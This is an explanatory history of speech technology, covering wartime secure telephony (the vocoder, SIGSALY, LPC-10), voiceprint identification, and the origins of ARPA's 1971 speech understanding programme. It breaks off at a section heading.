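# Military and government origins of speech communication with machines, and their influence on later voice systems

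## What counts as speech communication with machines, and who paid for research on it?

Speech communication with machines is the field of engineering that uses machines to carry, transcribe, interpret or identify the human voice. It includes dictation software, automatic captions, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and the coding that lets a mobile phone send a voice over a narrow channel. Telephone companies, universities and computer firms did much of the research. Governments paid for a great deal of it, above all the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States, beginning with encrypted voice links in the Second World War.

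The field covers four technical problems: coding speech for transmission, recognising the words, understanding what a speaker wants, and recognising who is speaking. All four involve the speech signal and share many techniques, but a machine that solves one may be useless for the others, and the sponsors did not all want the same problem solved. People often call all four "speech recognition", which hides these differences.

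### The signal and the four problems

Speech reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. In a vowel, the vocal cords vibrate around 100 times a second for a man and 200 for a woman, and the throat and mouth act as a filter, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. Moving the tongue, lips and jaw changes the filter and so the sound. A digital system measures the resulting wave at regular intervals. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech?*, gives 8,000 measurements a second as a common rate for telephone speech, and 64,000 bits a second as the transmission rate of basic telephony. A speaker produces about twelve speech sounds a second.

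Speech coding aims to send fewer bits while still rebuilding a voice that people can understand. This is possible because speech is repetitive. A vowel often contains eight or more cycles of much the same wave, and O'Shaughnessy notes that in ideal conditions a listener needs only one of them to identify the sound. A vocoder goes further by reducing speech to a few slowly changing measurements, sending those, and rebuilding speech from them at the far end. The machine does not have to identify any words, because the listener does that.

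Speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words. A recogniser can discard pitch, loudness and most of the fine detail of the sound wave as long as it produces the right words.

Speech understanding means working out what a speaker wants well enough to act on it, even if the machine mishears some words. The distinction between understanding and recognition was already explicit when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department began paying for speech understanding systems in the early 1970s. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, 1973), a report to ARPA from the Stanford Research Institute, described recognition as aiming to transcribe the sounds and words, and understanding as finding the intended message in relation to some task, despite errors.

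Walker's team simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a white box on it, and a robot arm to move them. Their sample sentence was "Put the black block in the box." The program used a grammar and the contents of the scene to predict which words could come next, then tested each candidate against the sound. Near the end of the sentence it tested adjectives, and "black" matched the recording, though only at the third of four confidence levels. Accepting it would have ended the sentence at "in the black", which is ungrammatical and, in this setting, meaningless. So the program backed up, tried nouns, and found that "box" matched at the highest level. The arm then moved the block. The example illustrates the argument for speech understanding, which is that knowledge of the task resolves ambiguities in the sound. The demonstration was very limited, however, because the team had not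 yet written acoustic tests for "put", "the" or "in". An operator typed those words, and the program identified only three of the seven words from sound.

Speaker recognition differs from the other tasks because the words hardly matter. The usual task is detection, which means deciding whether a known person, for whom some earlier speech is available, speaks in a new recording. The output is a yes or no, perhaps with a score. A speaker recogniser has to use the characteristics that a word recogniser has to ignore, such as the size of a speaker's throat or a habitual drawl.

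Real tasks combine these problems. The handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013) summarizes the general case as "who spoke what when?", since several people may be talking, often at once. Part of the answer comes from speaker diarization, which divides a recording by voice without necessarily identifying the speakers.

### Why recognising words is hard

Speech mostly lacks the spaces that separate words in print. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces a phonetic transcription of someone saying "they're kind of in between right now" on the telephone. Eight syllables begin within 1.2 seconds. The speaker drops the "d" of "kind" and the "t" of "right", and pronounces "in" as "im" before the "b" of "between". The "v" sound of "of" runs into that "im", producing the syllable "vim", which matches no word the speaker intended. A stock joke in the field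 is that "recognise speech" sounds like "wreck a nice beach", and the sound alone gives a machine little basis for choosing the first.

Variation makes recognition harder. One person repeating one word produces a visibly different sound wave each time, and the differences grow across speakers. A system trained on adults with a standard accent may do badly with children or regional dialects. Recording conditions add more variation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, contrast a head-mounted microphone in a quiet room with a distant one on a noisy street, or in a car with the window open.

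Vocabulary size matters just as much. Telling "yes" from "no" has been easy for decades, whereas open conversation may draw on 60,000 words or more. In *Military and Government Applications of Human-Machine Communication by Voice*, a survey of American users from the early 1990s, Weinstein observed that military applications often demanded more resistance to noise and to stress in the speaker's voice than civilian ones did, but also often allowed a restricted vocabulary and grammar, which makes recognition much easier.

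### Human-machine speech and human-human speech

Human-machine speech is speech that a person addresses to a machine, such as a command or a dictated letter. In human-human speech, people address each other, though a machine may process what they say.

Speech recognition accuracy depends on who is talking to whom, so a claim that recognition "works" means little without that information. People seem to speak more slowly and clearly when talking to machines, and people reading aloud do much the same. In figures Jurafsky and Martin collected for American English, roughly the best systems of 2023–24 got 1.4% of words wrong in cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% in telephone conversations between strangers, 11% in calls between family members and 25.5% at dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

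A sponsor may care about both speech addressed to a machine and speech between people that a machine analyses. Most of the uses in Weinstein's survey were of the first kind, such as a forward observer dictating a report in a set format or a sonar supervisor changing displays while walking about the command centre. Army aviation staff told Weinstein about a helicopter collision in which both pilots had been tuning radios, which may have been the main cause. Voice control would have left their hands and eyes free. The survey also mentions software to extract the gist of talk between pilots and air traffic controllers and so detect potential conflicts in the air.

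Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the same defence agency (by then called DARPA), made the distinction explicit in *Human Language Technology*, a 2002 talk about three of the agency's programmes. He divided the field by medium, speech or text, and by whether people were communicating directly with one another, or with or through a machine. Two of the programmes, EARS and TIDES, dealt with human-human communication. They were meant to help a limited number of analysts get through broadcasts, telephone conversations and text in several languages. Machines at the time mistranscribed 25–50% of the words in unclassified test conversations, and Wayne wanted to cut that to 5–10%, partly because analysts can read much faster than they can listen.

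The third programme, Babylon, was for translation between soldiers and people who did not speak English. Wayne's chart puts it on the human-machine side, even though the soldier wants to reach another person. With the Phraselator, the device then in the field, an American had to choose words to suit the machine by saying one of a few thousand stored phrases, and it played a recording of the equivalent in the other language. A call on an encrypted telephone also goes through a machine, but it is human-human speech because the callers do not have to choose their words to suit the device.

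### Counting the errors

The percentages above are word error rates. To compute one, a program lines up the recogniser's output with a human-made reference transcript of the speech, using the fewest possible changes to turn one into the other. It then counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words as errors.

Word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

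If a passenger tells a driver "do not turn left at the bridge" and a machine prints "do turn left at the bridge", one of the seven words is missing, so the word error rate is 1/7, or 14%. The missing word reverses the meaning of the instruction. The rate would also be 14% if the machine printed "do not turn left at a bridge", where the substitution is harmless. Critics have often objected that the measure weighs every word equally.

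Because insertions count as errors, the word error rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the system outputs "do not stop", there are two insertions against one reference word, so the rate is 200%. Natural conversation also used to produce high rates. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a family telephone call in which a thirteen-word line has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, a rate of 76.9%.

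A machine's measured error rate also depends on the transcript it is scored against, because people make mistakes when they transcribe. NIST's *ASR Metrics* reports a 10.3% word error rate for the human-made closed captions in a collection used to test the searching of spoken recordings. If a machine were scored against captions like those, the captioner's errors would count against it along with its own.

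### The sponsors and the institutions around them

A handful of American bodies recur throughout this history.

- ARPA, or DARPA, is the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, and it works mainly by paying others. It started in 1958 as ARPA and added the "D" for "Defense" in 1972. Weinstein (1994) explained the loss of the letter in 1993 as a sign of a broader charter. It came back in 1996.
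- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, which gives it a reason to care about speech coding, speech recognition and speaker recognition alike.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) shows the sort of problem that interested it: the world has more than 7,000 languages, and developers had built the existing systems for English and fairly clean recordings.
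- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, is a civilian agency that designs and runs tests. It distributes the standard free program for computing word error rate, and NIST (2024) dates its series of speaker recognition evaluations to 1996. The 2024 round drew 11 teams from 26 sites, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*.
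- The Linguistic Data Consortium, at the University of Pennsylvania, collects and distributes corpora, the recordings and transcripts on which researchers train and test systems. These can be very large. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set*, which it prepared with NIST, runs to about 10,321 hours.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, the first machine in the field was Radio Rex, a 1920s toy dog that preceded the work of all these bodies. The dog was made of celluloid and mounted on a spring. Sound energy at about 500 hertz, which is present in the vowel in "Rex", released the spring, so the dog seemed to come when called. In 1952 researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, described a machine that identified spoken digits with 97–99% accuracy for one speaker at a time.

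Federal money changed the scale of speech research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, records that ARPA committed $3 million a year to speech understanding for five years from 1971, declined to fund a follow-on, and returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. IBM continued its own research in between. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Wayne wrote that the agency was investing to make sure the technology existed because the Department of Defense would need it for a wide variety of applications.

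The results are harder to classify as military or commercial than one would expect from the budgets. James and Janet Baker, who founded the dictation company Dragon Systems in 1982, had worked at Carnegie Mellon University during the ARPA programme, then at IBM, then at a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Dragon supported itself through products, custom projects and government contracts, and later sold a quarter of its stock to a disk-drive maker. A laboratory's participation in a DARPA test also does not prove that DARPA funded its research. Wayne pointed out in 2002 that many participating groups had no funding from the agency, which paid for the tests while outside groups covered their own expenses.

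In outline, the main names and dates are these:

- 1943: SIGSALY
- 1952: the Bell Laboratories digit recogniser
- 1971–76: ARPA Speech Understanding Research; Hearsay, Harpy, HWIM
- 1970s: hidden Markov models; DRAGON, IBM
- 1984: Strategic Computing
- Late 1980s and 1990s: Resource Management, Air Travel Information System, Wall Street Journal, Switchboard, Broadcast News
- 1996: NIST speaker recognition evaluations
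- 1997: Dragon NaturallySpeaking, IBM ViaVoice
- 2002: EARS, TIDES, Babylon
- Mid-2000s: CALO, GALE
- 2011: Siri on the iPhone; IARPA Babel
- 2014: Alexa
- 2022: Whisper
- 2024: Moshi, GPT-4o voice

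## What did secret communications contribute before machines could recognise words?

Engineers who built secret telephones had to describe speech in very few numbers, though they could leave recognising the words to the listener. Some of their descriptions later helped machines recognise speech. The most important one began in the telephone business. The US armed forces adopted it during the Second World War, and the government then paid for decades of improvements.

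### Dudley's vocoder

Homer Dudley, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, began developing the vocoder in October 1928, according to *Dudley's Channel Vocoder*, a page from CCRMA, Stanford University's computer music centre. *A History of Vocoder Research at Lincoln Laboratory* (Gold, 1990) quotes Dudley's 1935 aim of sending speech as "low-frequency telegraph currents", which would make calls easier to keep secret and fit more of them into the same range of frequencies.

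In *The Carrier Nature of Speech*, Dudley (1940) compared a speaker to a radio transmitter. The vocal cords produce an audible tone, the carrier, which conveys almost nothing if it never changes. The message lies in the movements of the tongue, lips and jaw, which are too slow to hear. Dudley asked readers to imagine a "silent talker" who makes all the movements of speech while holding his breath. A lip reader can follow some of what he says, so the movements must contain information, but a listener needs a sound to carry it. An engineer could therefore capture the message by measuring only the slow changes, and supply a new carrier at the other end.

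The vocoder worked in this order:

1. Ten filters split the incoming speech into frequency bands. The lowest band ran from 0 to 250 hertz and each of the others was 300 hertz wide, so the top band ended at about 2,950 hertz.
2. Behind each filter, a circuit converted the rapid vibration in that band into a slowly changing current that followed its power.
3. Another circuit measured the pitch, which is the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate. If it found no regular vibration, it marked the sound as unvoiced, like "s" or "sh".
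4. The ten power currents and the pitch current went to the far end.
5. There, an oscillator buzzed at the measured pitch. For unvoiced sounds, a gas-filled tube hissed instead.
6. The buzz or hiss passed through ten matching filters. Each power current set the loudness of its own band, and a loudspeaker played the sum.

In the wartime version, each of the eleven currents could change no faster than 25 times a second, so together they needed about 275 hertz of bandwidth. An ordinary telephone line carries about 3,000 hertz.

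Dudley showed that the message could be separated from the carrier. When he replaced the buzz with the puffs of a locomotive or with instrumental music, the result sounded odd but listeners could still understand the words. The machine was cruder than a human throat, since it used either buzz or hiss and a "z" needs both. Dudley also noted that the carrier might help a listener tell whether Uncle Bill or Aunt Sue had said "ah", so discarding it could lose information important for identifying speakers.

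None of this was secret. Visitors to the 1939 World's Fair in New York could watch a woman produce whole sentences on the voder, a hand-operated version with fourteen keys, a wrist bar and a pedal.

### SIGSALY

Early in the war, senior American and British officials talked across the Atlantic by radio through a scrambler called the A-3. *Telephone Security* (2008) explains that the A-3 cut the speech spectrum into five bands, then swapped and inverted them. Only six of the 3,600 possible arrangements were usable. *The Start of the Digital Revolution* (Boone and Peterson, 2000) reports that a German station in the Netherlands was unscrambling the calls as they took place.

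Ralph Potter of Bell Laboratories surveyed about eighty patents for speech secrecy and concluded that a determined eavesdropper could defeat them all. Telegraph engineers had a better method, which Gilbert Vernam of AT&T had patented in 1919. It combined each on-off pulse of a teleprinter message with a random on-off pulse from a key tape. To use this method on speech, Potter first had to turn speech into digits, and the vocoder gave him only about a dozen slowly varying currents to digitise. He tried reducing each current to "on" or "off", which was secure but left the rebuilt speech too mangled to use. After experiments with up to ten levels per current, the team chose six as a compromise between voice quality and what a fading radio link could carry.

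The finished system, SIGSALY, had twelve channels, ten for the power in the frequency bands and two for pitch. Every 20 milliseconds, it rounded the value in each channel to a level from 0 to 5. It then added a random key digit, also from 0 to 5, and subtracted 6 if the total was more than 5, an operation called addition modulo 6.

If the speech level is 4 and the key digit is 3, the total is 7, so the transmitter subtracts 6 and sends 1. The receiver has the same key, so it subtracts 3 from 1 to get −2, then adds 6 to recover the 4. An eavesdropper who picks up the 1 learns nothing about the speech level, because all six key digits are equally likely and each would imply a different level. Ordinary addition would reveal some levels, since a total of 10 can only come from 5 plus 5.

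SIGSALY had twelve channels, each sending 50 digits a second, for a total of 600 digits a second. Each digit had six possible values and so carried about 2.58 bits, which gives a rate of about 1,550 bits a second. Campbell and Dean's *A History of Secure Voice Coding* gives a lower figure of 1,200.

Both ends needed the same random key, and each key could be used only once. Bell Laboratories sampled the electrical noise in large mercury-vapour tubes and recorded the results on sixteen-inch phonograph records, each holding twelve minutes of key. Couriers took matching records to the terminals at each end, which weighed about 55 tons apiece. Operators started the turntables at an agreed moment, used clocks accurate to about one part in ten million to keep them in step, and adjusted the timing by ear until the noise dropped and speech came through. They destroyed the records after use.

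SIGSALY opened between the Pentagon and London on 15 July 1943. Twelve terminals eventually carried more than 3,000 conferences before the Army retired the system in 1946. Sources disagree about how much Roosevelt and Churchill used it. Campbell and Dean write that the two men planned the D-Day invasion over it, but a note to their article says the extent of either man's use is unclear. According to *Telephone Security*, Churchill spoke on it often and Roosevelt never did.

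Boone and Peterson, in a brochure for the National Security Agency's history centre, credit SIGSALY with getting Bell's engineers and their government counterparts to think about communications in digital terms. That is plausible for the people who worked on it, but it cannot explain much about speech research elsewhere, because SIGSALY's existence and most of its patents stayed secret until 1976. Outside researchers could read about Dudley's filters and pitch circuit, but not about the digital telephone that Bell Laboratories had built from them.

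### Measuring whether people understood

A vocoder's output wave looks quite different from its input, so comparing the two does not show whether the machine works. Asking listeners what they heard is more useful. Harvard University's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory developed much of the standard method for such listening tests during the war, with government money, while studying how aircrews could communicate in noise.

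The laboratory's researchers called this articulation testing. One person read a list of fifty one-syllable words over the equipment, placing each word in a fixed phrase such as "You will write...", often with simulated aircraft noise. Several listeners wrote down the words, and the equipment's score was the percentage of all their answers that were correct. The lists contained the sounds of English in roughly their everyday proportions. Because the words were unrelated, listeners could not guess one from another. The laboratory also tested with sentences, scoring only key words, and listeners usually did better because the context helped.

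An articulation test, like word error rate, compares a list of words with a known original, but the listeners are people and the score measures the equipment between them and the speaker. The test gives no credit for a natural tone or a recognisable voice, which suited military needs. When Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Laboratories, opened the SIGSALY service, he admitted that speech sounded somewhat unnatural and that voices were not always recognisable. He still considered the service a success because people could understand what was said.

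J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, found at Harvard that listeners could understand most words after a circuit had clipped off nearly all the peaks of the sound wave. Like Dudley's locomotive, this was evidence that much of the wave is not needed to understand the words.

### Linear prediction and the secure telephone

For about twenty years after the war, American secure telephones used banks of filters like Dudley's. Transistors made them far smaller. Campbell and Dean give the weight of the KY-9 of 1953 as 565 pounds and that of the HY-2 of 1961, which ran at 2,400 bits a second, as 100 pounds.

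The sound quality was still poor. Users complained of a "Donald Duck" voice, and President Johnson refused to use the HY-2. Some of the trouble came from analogue parts, which drifted with age and temperature until the filters at the two ends no longer matched. Gold, who reviewed the work at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre run by MIT, explains that pitch detectors were also often wrong by a factor of two or three. A single missing pulse in a steady vowel could be audible, and listeners found it especially annoying when the machine hissed during a voiced sound.

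Linear prediction replaced the bank of filters with a calculation. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and at Nippon Telegraph and Telephone in Japan applied it to speech in the late 1960s. The method estimates each sample of the sound wave as a weighted sum of the samples just before it:

ŝ(n) = a₁s(n−1) + a₂s(n−2) + … + aₚs(n−p)

Here s(n) is the actual sample at step n, ŝ(n) is the estimate, and a₁ to aₚ are the weights. The prediction error is s(n) − ŝ(n). For every stretch of about 20 milliseconds, the coder finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors.

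A pure tone shows why this works. At 8,000 samples a second, the samples of a 500-hertz tone follow the rule s(n) = 1.848s(n−1) − s(n−2) exactly. Starting from 0 and 0.383, the rule gives 0.707, then 0.924, and so on through the whole wave. The two weights, 1.848 and −1, therefore fix the tone's frequency. Two weights can also describe one resonance of the throat and mouth, including how quickly it dies away, and ten are enough for four or five resonances, which covers the main ones in telephone speech.

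The receiver uses the same equation to build the speech. It adds the weighted sum of its previous outputs to a buzz or hiss, which replaces the prediction error. This is still a vocoder in Dudley's sense, with a sound source and a slowly changing filter, but a few weights now describe the filter.

Basic telephony uses 64,000 bits a second (8,000 samples of 8 bits each), about 27 times the 2,400 that Gold gives as the military's standard rate. LPC-10, the US government's standard coder, works on 180 samples at a time, or 22.5 milliseconds of speech. Ordinary telephone coding would use 1,440 bits for those samples. LPC-10 uses 54, of which 41 describe the filter, 7 the pitch and voicing, and 5 the loudness, while 1 keeps the two ends in step.

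Thomas Tremain of the NSA demonstrated LPC-10 running in real time on a computer in 1974, an idea that a former NSA research director had ridiculed. By the late 1980s the method was in the STU-III, a desktop secure telephone used across the government. Weinstein wrote in *Opportunities for Advanced Speech Processing in Military Computer-Based Systems* (1990) that the STU-III was probably the most significant operational military use of speech technology. He attributed its spread mainly to better chips, since the basic algorithm had changed little in ten years.

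The work also reached civilian telephones. Campbell and Dean say that Tremain gave LPC source code to researchers around the world, and that North American digital mobile phones used a modified form of CELP, a later coder from his team. Both men were his colleagues and their article is partly a tribute, so it may give him too much credit. Gold claims that Lincoln Laboratory had the first real-time linear prediction programs.

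The military also wanted rates well below 2,400 bits a second. Weinstein describes coders that reached 600–800 bits a second by sending the number of the nearest match in a stored codebook of sound patterns. Others matched longer stretches of speech and reached 200–400 bits a second, with marginal quality. He thought 50 bits a second would require a speech recogniser at the sending end, a speech synthesiser at the receiving end and a restricted vocabulary. A rough calculation shows why. English has about forty distinct speech sounds, so identifying one takes a little over 5 bits, and about twelve sounds a second take around 64 bits. Below that rate, the machine cannot describe the sound wave at all and has to work out what the speaker said.

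### Spectrographs and voiceprints

In the early 1940s Bell Laboratories also developed the sound spectrograph, and Potter again helped lead the work. It draws on paper roughly what a vocoder measures, but in finer detail. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker marks mean more energy. A vowel appears as a stack of dark bars at the resonant frequencies of the mouth and throat.

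In a popular history of voice identification, Ramsland says that acoustic scientists used the spectrograph during the war to try to identify enemy voices on telephones and radios. She refers readers to Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle*, which is poor evidence for this because it is set in the Soviet Union in December 1949.

The novel has a factual basis. In the late 1940s Solzhenitsyn was a prisoner at Marfino, a laboratory on the edge of Moscow where the Soviet security services made imprisoned engineers and scholars develop secret telephones. He worked on articulation tests there, using tables of syllables. His fellow prisoner Lev Kopelev, a linguist, later described in a memoir a recorded telephone call in which an unknown man warned the American embassy about a Soviet atomic spy. Kopelev compared spectrograms of the call with recordings of a few suspects and picked one.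 The episode shows that Soviet secret telephony, too, led to an interest in identifying speakers. It is weak evidence that the method worked, because the story comes from the people involved and a single choice from a short list cannot show how often such choices are wrong. Since Marfino's work was secret, it is better seen as a parallel to the work at Bell Laboratories than as a source for Western speech research.

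Police in the United States revived the idea in the early 1960s. According to Ramsland, New York police were receiving telephoned bomb threats against airlines, and the FBI asked Bell Laboratories for help. In 1962, Bell engineer Lawrence Kersta announced a method of "voiceprint identification" in the journal *Nature*, in which an examiner compared spectrograms of the same words by eye. Ramsland reports that Kersta claimed 99.65% accuracy.

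Despite its name, a voiceprint is less consistent than a fingerprint, because a person's spectrogram changes with every utterance. *Voiceprint Myth or Miracle*, a legal critique, adds that speech scientists did not know how to separate the features of a spectrogram that came from the speaker from those that came from the word. Examiners therefore could not tell which similarities between spectrograms mattered.

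The courts had begun to take an interest in the method, so the Acoustical Society of America asked some of its members to examine it. They published their review as *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms* (Denes, Bolt and colleagues, 1970). In 1972 the largest experiment to date found an error rate of about 6% when examiners used spectrograms alone. The same six reviewers then looked at the newer research and, in *Speaker identification by speech spectrograms* (Bolt, Cooper and colleagues, 1973), repeated their conclusion that reliability under practical conditions "has not been scientifically established". They did not consider a laboratory error rate sufficient, because real cases involve factors that an experiment may leave out. *Flexible voices*, a later review of how people perceive identity from voices, mentions that disguise, one such factor, led to poor matches.

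The FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences for its own study in 1976. The academy's 1979 report found that error rates "vary widely from case to case", as quoted in Crime Library's *Standards of Courtroom Admissibility*. A jury would therefore learn little about the case in front of it from an average accuracy figure. Voiceprints in this form lost their scientific standing, but companies now use the word for statistical speaker recognition, which does not depend on an examiner's visual judgment.

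### What speech recognition inherited

Li and Mills (2019), in *Vocal Features*, argue that machine speech recognition grew out of voice identification. Their history starts in 1908, with phonograph archives of "vocal portraits" that led researchers to look for the essential features of individual voices. Spectrograms later served the same purpose. In their account, the spectrogram collections then prompted a new use, recognising words by machine. The sound archive, which had recorded what made each voice unique, became an acoustic database that modelled what all speakers have in common.

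The argument is convincing about the shared materials. A spectrogram contains information about both the word and the speaker, and the same laboratory produced the spectrograph, the voiceprint and an early recogniser. Some people also worked on both voiceprints and recognisers, such as Peter Denes, who built a speech recogniser in 1959 and was later one of the six reviewers of voiceprints.

The case that speech recognition inherited ideas or data from voice identification is weaker, partly because of the dates. Voiceprints cannot be the source of Bell's digit recogniser, which appeared in 1952, ten years before Kersta's article. The older archives could be, but other origins are better documented. Lindgren's 1965 survey, *Machine recognition of human language*, describes the 1952 machine as a tracker of formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. A 1956 machine sorted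 sounds by features that linguists had proposed, such as whether the vocal cords were vibrating. Neither approach needed a theory of individual voices. The sponsors also had other priorities. Parker and Dockray, citing Li and Mills, say in *'All possible sounds'* that Bell, ARPA and IBM paid for most work on speech recognition and that their interests shaped it. Voice identification was probably one of several sources for the idea of vocal features, but there is little sign that later recognisers depended on its data.

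The vocoder has a more direct link to speech recognition. Lindgren reports that Dudley, the vocoder's inventor, built a new version of the Bell recogniser with a colleague in 1958. It matched incoming sound against stored patterns for sixteen basic elements of speech.

Recognisers kept using the vocoder's basic measurement, the energy in a set of frequency bands over a short interval. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, originally took in 80 such bands a hundred times a second. Many systems of the 1970s and 1980s compared sounds by their linear prediction weights, but most later ones returned to frequency bands, spaced to suit human hearing. Early recognisers based on hidden Markov models also used codebooks of sound patterns, which speech coders used to save bits.

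Recognisers for English mostly dropped the pitch signal, which had given vocoder engineers so much trouble, because it does little to distinguish one English word from another. They also did not need the buzz and hiss that vocoders used to rebuild the voice, or SIGSALY's encryption. Comparing spectrograms by eye also disappeared.

Secret telephony gave recognition research no method for deciding which word a sound represented. Lindgren writes that until the mid-1950s researchers expected word recognition to follow quickly once they could break the sound into its basic parts, but they found that the parts varied too much. The accuracy of Bell's 1952 digit machine fell to 50–60% when it had not been adjusted for the speaker. Denes and D. B. Fry added information about language to their 1959 machine, in the form of the probability that one speech sound would follow another. The machine handled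 only four vowels and nine consonants. The added information did little for its recognition of individual sounds but doubled the number of words it recognised correctly.

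## Why did ARPA fund speech understanding in 1971, and what did it get?

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter arguing that most work on speech recognition was a waste of money. Two years later ARPA committed $15 million to the subject. The agency's advisers accepted much of Pierce's account of how people understand speech, but they thought a machine could do something similar if its task was narrow enough.

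### Pierce's case against speech recognition

Pierce had earlier chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that human translators were better and cheaper than machines, and urged the agencies to spend money "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". The report contributed to a sharp fall in American funding for machine translation.

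Pierce's 1969 letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", was much ruder. IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021) reproduces his summary, which begins, "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

Pierce's main technical point was that people follow speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by recognising each sound. *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective (Furui, 2015), gives the example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Both hear the same sounds, so the difference must lie in what they already know. Pierce concluded that nobody could build a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that types whatever anyone says, without giving it a native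 speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

Pierce also saw no economically sound use for small, special-purpose recognisers, which he said were about 95% accurate with small vocabularies and few speakers. Computers already had keyboards, punched cards and screens, and talking to one seemed to him like driving a car with reins. This was the weakest part of his case, because most people speak several times faster than they type, and some need their hands for other work.

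He was also scathing about method. The typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained." A recogniser has many interacting parts, so neither a good result nor a bad one shows which part is responsible. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University, later gave figures that support this complaint. He counted 10 to 15 design decisions in a speech system, each with three to ten workable options, and estimated that this allowed between a million and a hundred million different systems. He thought it impossible to judge any one choice outside a complete system.

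According to Furui, the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from Nippon Telegraph and Telephone restarted it. The government, by contrast, funded speech understanding research through ARPA in 1971.

### The Newell group's answer

The idea for the programme came from Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office and believed that speech would greatly improve communication between people and computers. In a talk printed in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), William Woods of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) said that ARPA gathered specialists in computing, linguistics and phonetics. It asked whether they could build a system in three years that had a 10,000-word vocabulary, worked in real time, coped with noise and accepted any number of speakers. After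 a couple of days they said no and proposed five years, 1,000 words, a cleaner signal than a telephone provides, and a restricted set of sentences.

Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, chaired the group. The group reasoned that if people understand speech by guessing from what they know, a machine needs knowledge to guess from. Huang, Baker and Reddy's *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* lists the six levels of knowledge discussed in the group's 1971 report: acoustic, parametric, phonemic, lexical, sentence and semantic. They run from the raw sound, through speech sounds and words, to grammar and meaning. Nobody could give a machine everything a native speaker knows, but a machine that answered questions about one database needed only the words, grammar and facts relevant to it. The machine also did not have to produce a perfect transcript, as long as it gave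 the right answer.

An experiment early in the programme tested whether such knowledge could make up for unclear sound. Researchers first tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms without using grammar or meaning. They were wrong about 25% of the time, even though they could name several possibilities for a sound. They then used a computer to find vocabulary words that fitted their partial descriptions, and chose combinations that made sense. This way they identified 96% of the words, and almost all the errors were confusions between "a" and "the". The experiment supported Pierce's premise, because the sound alone was not enough. It also showed that a limited vocabulary and some knowledge of language could supply most of what was missing, at least when people did the reasoning.

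Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the group's targets. By 1976 a system should:

- accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers of General American English
- work in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker
- handle about 1,000 words, which the designers could choose to some extent
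- use a highly artificial grammar and a tightly constrained task
- interact gracefully with the user
- misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences
- respond within a few times real time on a computer that performed 100 million instructions a second

Setting the targets in advance partly answered Pierce's complaint about method, because everyone would know in 1976 whether a system had passed. But most of the conditions made the problem easier, and the group set no minimum difficulty for the grammar.

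### The search for military uses

According to Woods, ARPA started from a general belief in the value of speech, not from a request by the armed forces. It then paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the military, to look for applications. RAND published its reports in 1973 and 1974, when the programme was well under way, so they are better evidence of how ARPA hoped to use the research than of why ARPA funded it.

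*The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (Turn, 1974) described the general advantages of speech. A person can speak while using both hands, while walking or in total darkness. People speak spontaneously at 2.0 to 3.6 words a second, compared with typing speeds of 1.6 to 2.5 for a skilled typist and 0.2 to 0.4 for an untrained one. Speech was therefore much faster than typing for a pilot or an officer, but only somewhat faster for a trained clerk.

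In *Military Applications of Speech Understanding Systems*, Turn, Hoffman and Lippiatt (1974) studied how speech understanding could help in particular military jobs. A pilot alone in an aircraft could control its electronics by voice. An Army observer in the field could report directly to a computer. On the Navy's P-3C submarine-hunting aircraft, speech could reduce the workload of the officer coordinating the search. On an assault ship, the officer in charge of disembarkation could use it to keep a rapidly changing database up to date. For the 1980s and 1990s, they imagined automatic translation of foreign speech, dictation typewriters, and computerised "staff officers".

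Turn and colleagues argued partly on financial grounds. The United States had moved to all-volunteer forces, and personnel accounted for 56% of the 1974 defence budget, so even an expensive speech system could pay for itself if it made a copilot unnecessary. But they had almost no information on what such a system would cost. They expected the military to need greater accuracy than laboratory systems offered, and pointed out that an urgent task might leave the user no time to clarify what they meant. A simpler machine that recognised one word at a time could also do many of the jobs, at least in a limited form.

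### How the four systems worked

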